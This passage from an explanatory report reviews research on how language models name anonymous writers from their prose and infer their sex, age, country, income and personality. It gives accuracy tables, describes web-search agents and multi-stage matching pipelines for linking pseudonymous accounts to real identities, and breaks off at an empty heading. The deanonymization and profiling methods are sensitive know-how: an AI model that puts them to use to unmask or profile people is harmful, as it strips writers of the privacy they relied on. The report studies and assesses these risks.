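| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Six researchers' reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
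| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The scoring rules differ slightly by type of text. For the ICML reviews, a name counts as correct even if the model abbreviates the first name or adds or omits a middle name. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's score from 55.5% to 50.2%. The researchers inspected the answers and found few false matches under the looser rule. For papers, naming any co-author counts as correct. For Reddit, the model must give the exact username, which usually isn't the person's real name. A correct answer connects the comment to the account's other posts, which may reveal who the person is.

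AI-written text lowers the scores for journal reviews and papers. A review written by a chatbot contains much less of the reviewer's own prose. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39.3% of the rest. Excluding the papers that Pangram labelled as AI-written raises the model's score on papers from 46.2% to 57.3%.

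How often a model can name a reviewer also depends on the journal. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals. Opus 5.5 named 48 of 84 reviewers at those journals (57%), but only 183 of 1,437 at the others (13%). The *Nature* journals tend to choose prominent reviewers, and a model has probably seen more of those reviewers' writing.

The three rival explanations for Piper's result can't account for these scores. The average ICML reviewer wrote four to five of the reviews, so a model that kept repeating a few famous names would almost always be wrong, but Fable 5.2 was right about 8,400 times. Daumé's account details could have helped only with reviews by Daumé, and very few of the 3,342 reviewers can be known for quizzing chatbots about authorship. Any of the explanations may still apply to some of the anecdotes, and a preference for well-known names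 may explain many of the wrong guesses.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in this test with downloadable weights, identified almost no authors. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) also found open models weak at the task. The models were ineffective when given only author labels but improved when the prompt included samples of each author's writing or descriptions of their style. Poor results from an open model are therefore weak evidence about what Fable 5.2 can do.

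### Whom the models recognise

On Reddit, the chance of recognition rises steeply with the amount a person posts. Desai and colleagues counted each user's posts and comments in the same forum, or subreddit, over the 12 months to May 2026:

| Posts and comments in a year | Texts tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
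| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Heavy posters also supplied more of the test texts, which raises the overall score. Fable 5.2 named the user for 31% of comments but identified only 26% of users even once. Its score also depended on the forum. It named the user for 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but for 13% in one on anthropology. The researchers suggest this may be because AI companies train more heavily on programming forums to make their models better at coding.

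Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of only 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. It named the author of half the stories by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and of all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000.

Nobody outside the AI companies can check how much of someone's writing a model trained on. As a proxy, the researchers gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the ratings. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated 0 and was right on 76% of reviews by those it had rated 3.

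This rating predicts success better than the more obvious measures. A randomly chosen Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified has a higher familiarity rating than a randomly chosen one it didn't identify about 89% of the time. For posting activity, the figure is 78%. Among ICML reviewers, paper and citation counts hardly predicted whether Fable 5.2 would recognise someone (correlations of 0.13 and 0.11). The number of times a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a public collection of training text predicted recognition somewhat better (0.31). Academic standing seems to matter less than how often a person appears in web text.

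Ratings from one company's model also predict the success of another company's model. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 35% of journal reviews by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated 1.5 or higher, and for 4.5% of the others. The ratings therefore probably reflect more than one model's willingness to use a name, even though a model will rarely guess a username it doesn't know. The result would make sense if both companies trained on much of the same text.

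The set of recognisable people also depends on how long a model works on the problem. Developers can set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through before answering. The researchers tried the lowest and highest settings on a sample of 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for accounts with valid answers at both settings:

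| How familiar the model rated the account | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | +8.0 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| A little familiar | +35.8 | +21.4 | +12.4 |
| Moderately familiar | +11.9 | +14.5 | +6.8 |
| Very familiar | −1.4 | +11.8 | +11.0 |

Fable 5.2 already attributes about 90% of comments by very familiar users correctly at the lowest effort setting, so more effort can hardly improve that result. The biggest gain is for users who are only slightly familiar to it. The figure of 35.8 comes from only 19 accounts and could be far from the true value. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort in the main tests, not the maximum, so a determined user could get better results than those tests show.

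Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, with about 30 stories in each group. In the six researchers' own files, it recognised the author of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter notes that summarise other people's reviews. Only two of the six researchers wrote meta-reviews, so part of that difference may be due to who wrote them rather than their length.

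### How far to trust a confident answer

For someone trying to unmask a writer, knowing which answers to believe matters more than overall accuracy. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more on a quarter of the public texts, and was right on 87% of those. Out of 1,000 public texts, it would therefore name the right person for about 217 of those 250 and the wrong person for about 33. It would be right on only about 7% of the other 750. Counting only answers with a confidence of 80% or more, it would name the wrong person about three times in the 1,000.

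The confidence figures are therefore useful but badly calibrated. Across all the public texts, Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17%, while it was right 27% of the time. It understates its chances, which is the safer direction. Other models are less reliable:

| Model | Answers with confidence of 25% or more | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% |
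| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% |

Asking a model the same question several times is another way to check its answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each Reddit comment. It gave the same username all five times for 404 of 1,240 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. For another 12% of comments, it was right in some runs and wrong in others. Stevens and his readers may have seen this kind of variation, but it would not explain a success rate of zero with a newer model.

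These results are remarkable by the standards of earlier stylometry. The 2012 program that searched 100,000 blogs reached a precision of just over 80% while identifying about 10% of authors, and the right author was always on its list of candidates. Fable 5.2 had no such list, and many of its test authors were people it could not have learned about.

A model's answer would face serious objections as evidence in court. A forensic examiner should report a likelihood ratio and let the judge or jury decide who wrote the text. A model's confidence is a single estimate of how likely it is that a particular person wrote the text, and it may already include an assumption that a famous columnist is more likely than an unknown one to have written any given column. Nobody has converted these confidence figures into likelihood ratios and measured their Cllr.

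As with the blog search, precision also depends on who the writers are. Suppose an employer runs the model on 1,000 anonymous staff comments, and the model can recognise only a tenth as many writers as in the public test. If it still gave 33 wrong names, the right ones would drop from 217 to about 22, and only 40% of the names would be correct. The model might also give fewer wrong names if it were less confident about writers it didn't know, but only a test on similar comments would show whether it does. An error rate measured on one model also may not hold for its successor, as Stevens found when he moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

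### Style or subject?

A model that names a paper's author may simply know who works on its topic. In the topic test by Desai and colleagues described earlier, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

A full paper's richer content explains part of that rise, and the wording of the prompts may explain some more. Only the full-text prompt asked who wrote the paper, while the others told the model that authorship was not the question. The authors also wrote the abstract, so it already contains some of their style. The safest conclusion is that topic alone reveals a lot about who wrote a research paper, and the full text reveals somewhat more.

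Reviews are a better test, because many people could review a given paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when it saw the full review. Nearly all of its success therefore came from the review itself, though that includes the reviewer's opinions and favourite references as well as the wording.

Reviewers often recommend their own papers, which makes them much easier to identify, though models can sometimes name them without this clue. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest. The reviews with self-citations, 7% of the total, accounted for about a quarter of its correct answers. AI-written reviews widen the gap, because they make up about half of all the reviews and models almost never identify the reviewer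 from them. When these are excluded, Gemini 4 Argon's score on reviews without a self-citation doubles, from 12.5% to 24.6%. Self-citations also make papers easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 72% of papers with self-citations and 42% of those without.

Two other findings suggest that wording matters. Rewriting the six researchers' reviews with AI to hide their style cut accuracy from about 41% to about 15%. Opus 4.7 also identified Stevens from his account of a jiu-jitsu move, although it had little reason to connect him with the sport.

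Models' own explanations are weak evidence of whether they rely on content or style. They usually mention both. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it relied on the layout of the review form. This is consistent with the model relying heavily on content, if its explanations reflect how it reached the name. Piper thought that the explanations she received were made up afterwards. Claude justified one answer by saying that people in the effective altruism movement, which she has written about, famously love the film she had reviewed, but she doesn't believe they do. Explanations by four other models for the ICML reviews were more accurate. Desai and colleagues found that a search-assisted check supported 96% of the factual claims it could assess, though even a true fact about a reviewer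 may have played no part in the guess.

### What this means for chat messages

Desai and colleagues tested no chat messages. People write reviews, papers and stories with care and often at length, but chat messages are usually short, and many consist of a question, an error message or pasted text that someone else wrote. Even the Reddit comments in the study had at least 200 words and came from forums chosen because long posts are common there. Most of the people whose writing was tested also publish under a name or username that a model could have learned, whereas many chatbot users have published almost nothing.

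The closest large test, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used transcripts of interviews that an Anthropic model conducted with people. But the system could search the web, so the test doesn't show what a model can work out from the messages alone.

Individual cases add only a little more evidence that models can identify people in ordinary conversation. Stevens wrote his jiu-jitsu paragraphs as a reply to Claude in an earlier conversation, so they were a real chat message, though an unusually long and polished one. Piper believes that Claude knows who she is "within a few exchanges of any substance". In her published tests, however, she gave the model drafts and asked it to name the author, so the results don't show that it identifies her when they are talking about something else.

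But a conversation accumulates text. Five messages as long as the one about curlews would contain 210 words, just over the minimum that Desai and colleagues set for Reddit. If the student who wrote them also posted every day on a programming forum under a fixed username, a model might well recognise the account. The results for unfamiliar writers suggest that the model would almost certainly fail to name a student who had published nothing, even after a much longer conversation.

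## How much easier is identification with candidates or web search?

A model working from memory can name only people it learned about in training. If it has candidates to compare or can search the web, it can also identify people who weren't in its training data. The student who wrote about curlews may have published nothing, but a supervisor has their emails, and the university's website may describe their project. In most tests, this extra information raises accuracy a great deal. Most of the gain comes from facts people disclose, such as where they work and what they work on. Their writing style contributes much less.

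### A list of names

Even a list of names alone can help. In a test by Desai and colleagues, the published list of ICML reviewers raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers were missing from the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. The model therefore named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews it could have got right.

The list rules out people who didn't review for the conference, and it may bring up a name the model would otherwise have missed. It contains no information about anyone's style, so both effects depend on the model already associating the names with some research or prose. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* covers the opposite case, in which three small open models had to choose between bloggers identified only by labels. The best model picked the right blogger 43% of the time from three candidates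 and 8% from 15, compared with 33% and 7% for guessing.

### Searching the web

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues started with 338 Hacker News users whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, leaving out names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that would lead straight to the person. An agent that could search the web then tried to identify each person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

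The agent worked from a description of the person rather than their prose, so style can have played almost no part. The description could still include employers, universities, hobbies and colleagues' names. Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links an account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and has probably been less careful in their posts.

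The agent did worse when people disclosed less. It identified 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums on Reddit, but 9 of 36 who asked for comments on their CVs in a forum for software engineers. Many of the engineers discussed general technical questions without mentioning an employer or a project.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, removed personal style altogether by having a model write 822 interviews about people's work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. They removed all personal names and other direct identifiers, such as the title of a book the speaker claimed to have written. The five best systems still named the right person for 47% to 48% of the interviews.

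Some of this success came from memory, since three open models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without web search. Search helped partly by confirming guesses. In 22% of interviews, one of the three models, Kimi K3, searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it. In another 19%, it first found the name in the search results. Search also raised the share of interviews for which Kimi K3 gave a confident answer from 12% to 39%, and over 90% of its confident answers were right in both cases.

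These people had also publicised themselves, so the results are weak evidence about the average person. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and could verify a match for only 43 (3.4%). The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of names to check against. Scientists are easier to find because their projects lead to published papers. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists from the same collection who had described past research, and judged that it had identified nine.

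Web search is far less useful when a text contains few facts about its author, as with news articles, whose facts concern other people. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had their agent, SALA, propose 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The true author was among them for only 1.2% of the articles, or 21% when SALA proposed 100 names. SALA ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and a newer one might do better.

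### Searching a large pool

Nobody can tell how many people the agent has considered when it searches the open web. To measure how the number of candidates affects identification, Lermen and colleagues built a second system that searches a fixed pool in four stages. In the *extract* stage, a model summarizes the identifying details in each person's posts, such as their job and interests. The *search* stage converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates closest to the target. In the *reason* stage, a model compares this shortlist with the target and picks one candidate or none. The *calibrate* stage gives each match a score, and the system reports only matches above a chosen threshold.

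The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and had the system look for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. These are the shares of people it found at two levels of precision:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

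Most of the improvement at 99% precision comes from having a model reason about the shortlist. Embeddings are good at finding people with similar careers, but a model can detect that two similar people went to different universities.

The classical method is a weak baseline here. It compares 332 attributes, such as cities and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones. Its designers developed the approach to identify people from their film ratings in a supposedly anonymous data set that Netflix had released, and it does much better on that data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that it identified 56.0% of people even with very few ratings, compared with 79.2% for agents based on language models. Film ratings contain no prose, so the agents' advantage on this data has nothing to do with style.

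Recall falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues' full system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates, 63% among 10,000 and 55% among 89,000. If recall fell by about nine percentage points with each further tenfold increase, it would be 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but the researchers had no pools that large to test.

How much people disclose matters more. In another test, the researchers represented each of 9,781 Reddit users only by the films they had discussed, then tried to match each person's comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

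### When there may be no match

As in the 2012 search of 100,000 blogs, everyone in the LinkedIn test had a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when some people have none, here with simpler symbols:

precision = πR / [πR + πW + (1 − π)F]

π is the share of people who have a match in the pool. R is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, which is its recall, and W is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match to whom it assigns an account anyway. Suppose R is 50% and W and F are both 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 98%. If only one person in 100 does, it drops to 33%.

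The researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to rejoin them, to see how much recall a stricter threshold would leave. They report that a version of the system without its final ranking step could still find about 9% of the users who had a match at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had one.

The test was much too small to establish that result. To reach 90% precision when matches are so rare, the system can wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no match. The test included about 5,000 such people, so the estimate must use a threshold at which none of them was falsely matched. But with zero errors in 5,000, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence), which would put precision at only about 1.5%.

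### Comparing whole texts

A summary of someone's life discards most of their wording. A model can instead compare the disputed text with the candidates' own texts, but there may be too many to read at once. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026; not the pair behind SALA) addresses this with a knockout tournament. An embedding search first shortens the list where necessary. The system then divides the texts into random groups, and a model picks the two in each group most likely to share an author with the disputed text. The winners form new groups, and the process repeats until at most 20 texts remain. The system runs the tournament five times with different groups and adds up the scores, so one bad decision has little effect on the result.

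| Texts | Pool | Same author in top 5 | Same author in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 147,367 reviews over three years | 28% | 44% |
| Blog posts | 15,000 posts by 1,500 people | 74% | 94% |
| Enron emails | 8,700 emails by 174 people | 74% | 88% |

The emails come from staff of Enron, a failed energy company. A list counts as a success if it includes at least one other text by the same person, which is more likely when the pool has many texts by each person. A random list of 20 would succeed for about 0.1% of the reviews and 1% of the blog posts, but for about 11% of the emails, because the pool has 49 other emails by the same writer.

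The review result is the most striking but also the least certain. Nobody outside the conference knows who wrote the reviews, so nine reviewers submitted 25 of their own and reported which of the suggested matches were also theirs. The 44% is 11 of those 25 reviews. A successful match links two anonymous reviews without naming the reviewer, although the name would be known if any of the linked reviews revealed it.

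The experiments don't separate style from other clues to who wrote a text. The researchers told the model to compare style, but it saw the full texts, and the embedding search ranks texts mainly by meaning. Subject matter can therefore help with identification, because reviewers usually receive papers in their own field and bloggers return to the same friends and hobbies. An email sign-off may also include a nickname even after the sender's details are removed.

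*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024), an early benchmark for the same task, suggests that the difference matters. One of its tests used pairs of newspaper articles, half by the same author on different topics and half by different authors on the same topic. When GPT-4-turbo declared a match, it was right 74% of the time, but it missed about half the true matches. Four other models were right between 48% and 56% of the time, about the same as guessing.

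### Matching chatbot users to their earlier messages

A chatbot company can also draw candidates from the conversations it already stores. Some people try to avoid being identified this way by using services that forward their prompts without their name or internet address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could match such prompts to a user's earlier conversations.

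They used real conversations from two collections, one of general chats and one of programmers working with coding agents. The median conversation contained 45 words from the user in the first collection and 58 in the second, so the user's text was often about as long as the curlew message. The system learned from all or part of the oldest three quarters of each collection, then tried to match the conversations in the most recent quarter to their users. Some users in the most recent quarter had no earlier conversations, and the researchers set the threshold so that the system wrongly matched at most 10% of them.

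At that setting, the system correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to about 10% of the 500 to 1,500 general users. Random guessing would do so for at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the general users. The result for general users is well above chance but of limited practical use. If the company had earlier conversations for only half the users, it could wrongly match about as many strangers as it correctly identified users.

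Programmers are probably identifiable because they return to the same project. The researchers removed usernames, file paths and repository names, but not the subject of the work. Rewriting the prompts in a different style barely reduced the system's success, which also suggests that it relied on content. For general users, counting four-character sequences, which reflect topic as well as style, worked about as well as embeddings, and slightly better when the system was allowed fewer false matches.

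### How much is due to style

The LinkedIn, Netflix and AgentDoxx results are for identification from disclosed facts. The tournament and the chatbot study combine facts with style in unknown proportions. Of the new systems, only SALA's article-comparison step comes close to testing style alone.

For that step, SALA reduces each article to 12 features, including average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, amount of punctuation and tone. A language model then judges how likely it is that two sets of values belong to the same author. The researchers first tested whether the system could recognise articles by particular journalists in a set where half the articles were by other people. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With 500 earlier articles by each journalist, the system scored 0.83 when it had one journalist to recognise, 0.60 with three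 and 0.36 with ten.

The system did worse when it had to find the author in a large database of journalists. A search by keyword and meaning, which matches content rather than style, put the true author among 20 candidates for 78% of articles. Choosing among the candidates by style was much harder. The system's first guess was right for 7.8% of all articles, and for 12.5% of those where the true author was on the shortlist. A random pick from such a shortlist would be right 5% of the time.

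Even these modest scores may partly reflect newspaper editing rather than the journalists' own style. Several features are totals, such as the number of different words or punctuation marks, so they depend on the length of the article, which an editor often decides. Editors also impose a house style, and the articles came from many publications. Vocabulary measures, which include one of these totals, scored highest, at 0.73, when the system used one kind of feature at a time to recognise a single journalist.

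SALA's weak results also reflect an older model, GPT-4.1. Fable 5.2 can name some authors without any samples, and it might do far better than GPT-4.1 with 500 articles by each candidate. None of these studies tested such a strong model with samples of people's writing while keeping the topic constant.

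## How well do models infer demographics, personality and beliefs?

A model can profile even people who have published nothing, because it only needs to have learned how different groups write and what they write about. Given a long chat history, models infer a user's country well and sex fairly well. They are worse at inferring age and income, and worse still at personality. They can often tell a committed Democrat from a committed Republican, but they do much worse when they also have to classify moderates.

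### From Reddit profiles to chat histories

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the public comments of 520 Reddit users, about 11 per user, and asked them to infer eight personal attributes. GPT-4, the best of the nine, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. In one example, a commenter complains of always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

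| Attribute | People scored, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The researchers inferred the Reddit users' attributes from their comments and the forums they posted in, without asking the users themselves. They recorded an attribute only when they were fairly sure of it, which gave them 1,066 answers out of a possible 4,160 and left about three quarters of the attributes out of the test. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader who had already found evidence for an answer, not how often it would be right about a random Reddit user. The income result is based on only 40 answers, of which GPT-4 got 25 right.

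Later researchers asked the writers directly. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, sex and country. They removed every message in which a filter had detected a statement such as "I am 25" or "as a mother", and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, guess the three traits from what remained. The recall rates they report for each group imply these overall results:

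| Trait | Model right | Always naming the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country, with no list to choose from | 81% | 43% (India) |
| Sex | 76% | 66% (male) |
| Age, in four brackets | 52% | 40% (25–34) |

These figures are much lower than GPT-4's, mainly because the test includes people whose messages revealed little about them. They also come from Llama, a fairly weak model. Open models did far worse than Claude Fable 5.2 at naming authors, and the best current models would probably beat Llama at profiling too, but nobody has tested them on these histories.

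### Sex

Llama recognised 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. Two thirds of the users were men, so a model that answers "male" too often can still get a fairly high overall score while recognising only half the women. Zaman and Garimella studied 212 of the Indian participants in more detail. For this group, the model's weighted F1 score for sex (the average of the F1 scores for men and women, weighted by group size) was 0.88. Always answering "male" would have scored 0.74, because 174 of the 212 were men.

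Shorter texts contain less evidence, and a single Reddit comment seems to be only weak evidence of its writer's sex, at least for a simple classifier. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on over a million comments by people who had stated their sex, age, country or personality type elsewhere on Reddit. They kept only the forums that looked most promising for each trait. Sex was the easiest trait to predict. Averaged over the forums tested, its F1 score was 0.25 higher than that of a program that always names the most common group. If the two groups were equal in size, that program would score 0.33 and a coin toss would score 0.5, so a gain of 0.25 would mean a score of about 0.59.

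Models do better with a whole social media profile, but then they can use more than the writing. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) gave two OpenAI models only the usernames of 1,384 people on X whose traits were known from a survey. The models looked up the accounts and inferred sex most reliably. In a smaller test on invented accounts, they did about as well on suspended accounts, which showed only a name and a picture, as on the others, so they probably relied on the name and picture.

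### Age

On the ChatGPT histories, Llama predicted age only slightly better than a conventional classifier trained on features of the text (weighted F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.48), but its advantage was much larger for sex and country. When Llama reached a stable correct answer, it typically settled on sex and country within the first 5% of the history, but needed 70% of it to settle on age. It did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

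*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows how a model can go wrong on a short text. Three biology students, aged 17, 28 and 45, were asked in an exam what happiness is and whether they were happy, and they answered by hand. The 17-year-old wrote 56 careful words, starting by calling happiness a concept with numerous interpretations. The 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Lee gave six models all three answers and asked them to match each one to a label giving the writer's age and sex, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, the models had to estimate the ages without labels.

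| Model | Matches right, all three texts | Average stated confidence | Right on the 17-year-old, with labels | Right on the 17-year-old, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

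An estimate without labels counted as right if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17. Even Fable 5 usually failed this version, so its high score with labels came partly from ruling out the other two. Stated confidence did not predict accuracy, and DeepSeek V4 was both the most confident model and the least accurate. When Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations.

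Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, and this set is deliberately hard because the youngest writer sounds the oldest. But the result does show that models repeatedly mistake formality for a sign of age. Adding one sentence to remind the models that writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models.

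### Native language and region

Writing style reveals native language more directly than any other trait, because people carry habits of grammar and word choice from their first language into English. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024) reports that GPT-4 identified the writer's first language in 91.7% of the essays in TOEFL11, a collection of English exam essays by speakers of 11 languages, compared with about 9% for random guessing. On a second collection, written by more proficient learners, GPT-4 reached 95.5%.

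Five open models scored between 13.6% and 75.8% on the same collections, all worse than a simple classifier that counts words. Some gave nearly the same answer every time; Gemma mostly guessed French. GPT-4's lead over these models is so large that the study raises the possibility that it had seen the essays, with their labels, in training. The classifier's results show that the essays do contain the information, but not how much of GPT-4's score comes from inferring the answers from the text and how much from recalling the labels.

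The essays also make any model look more accurate than it would be on chat messages. Every writer was learning English, so the test can't measure how often a model would mistake a native speaker for a non-native one. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to an English message seems to have made this mistake. The curlew message is another hard case, because its writer may be a learner or a speaker of Indian English.

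Inferring a writer's region depends more on vocabulary and subject matter. Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, organisations and dates. GPT-4 still located 55% of the writers, compared with 86% from the unedited comments. The remaining text included local slang and references such as the hook turn.

Country was the easiest of the three traits to infer from the ChatGPT histories, but place names in the text may have made it too easy. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but its methods section mentions them only in connection with a separate count of personal disclosures. If they stayed in, a question about a clinic in Lagos would have revealed the user's country. Language also helped. The model recognised 81% of the Brazilians, many of whom wrote in Portuguese, but only 53% of the Pakistanis.

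### Ethnicity, education and income

There is much less evidence about ethnicity. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, measured how often models guess whether a writer is Black or White, but the questions had no known author, so the study couldn't measure how often the guesses were right. Zaman and Garimella recorded the caste of their Indian participants but chose not to test whether a model could infer it, because they feared this would lend legitimacy to caste profiling.

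The best recent figures for education and income come from the same 212 Indians. Using their ChatGPT histories, Llama scored 0.78 for education (three levels) and 0.56 for monthly income (four brackets). It did better on income using their Google searches (0.62), probably because people search for specific prices and products. If most of the participants were graduates, which is plausible for people who do paid tasks online and use ChatGPT, always answering "graduate" would also score well on education. The results are consistent with the 2023 Reddit study, in which education and income were GPT-4's two weakest attributes.

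### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. They measure these traits by asking people to rate statements about themselves. Researchers then test whether the traits a model infers from a person's text agree with that person's answers.

The largest test on chat logs gives modest results. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained small language models to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports a top accuracy of 61%, with results best for agreeableness and emotional stability and poor for conscientiousness. Guessing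 would be right 33% of the time if the three levels were equally common.

Accuracy depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms, so if the baseline were 33%, accuracy would be about 48%. The models also did better with longer histories.

Other kinds of text give conflicting results. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models rated the speakers in 555 interviews, and the strongest correlation with the speakers' self-reports was 0.27. The ratings therefore accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in self-reports (0.27 squared). In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, seven commercial models scored streams of thought and daily video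 diaries, and their scores converged with self-reports. People may reveal more of their character when recording whatever is on their mind than when answering an interviewer's questions, and both probably reveal more than asking for help with a spreadsheet.

Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a November 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* that compared models with human readers. The Mainz psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff asked 70 people and seven language models to describe themselves in German, including their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten people and six chatbots then judged the writers' personalities from the texts. Both groups could draw some conclusions, but the chatbots rated the human writers as more open and higher in self-esteem than the human readers did. The university's account doesn't include the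 accuracy of these judgements. Its figures of 83% for humans and 67% for chatbots are for telling human texts from AI-written ones. The texts were also easy to judge from, since the writers were answering questions about their own character.

Agarwalla and Sayer found personality slightly harder to predict than sex, age or country. They used the four Myers-Briggs categories, a popular scheme that sorts people into types such as introvert and extravert. Introversion was hard to detect in a forum for teenagers, where people wrote short, jokey replies in slang, and easier in political forums, where they argued at length.

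### Political and religious views

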